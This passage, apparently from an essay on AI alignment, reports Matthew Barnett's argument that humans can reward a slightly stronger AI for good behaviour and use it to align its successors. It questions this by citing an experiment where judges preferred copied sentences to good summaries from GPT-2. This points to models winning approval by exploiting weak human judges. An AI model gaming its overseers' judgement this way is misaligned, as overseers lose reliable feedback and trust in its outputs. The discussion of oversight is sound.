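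In 2023, Barnett avoided claiming that alignment was easy, but he has since become more confident. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that current evidence fits earlier theoretical arguments that alignment would be easy. He argued that people should be able to tell whether an AI slightly more capable than they are is acting badly, and reward it accordingly. That AI can then help them align the next one, and so on. The first step depends on the quality of human judgement, which has a mixed record. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the judges preferred copied sentences to good summaries even when supervising a model as weak as GPT-2.
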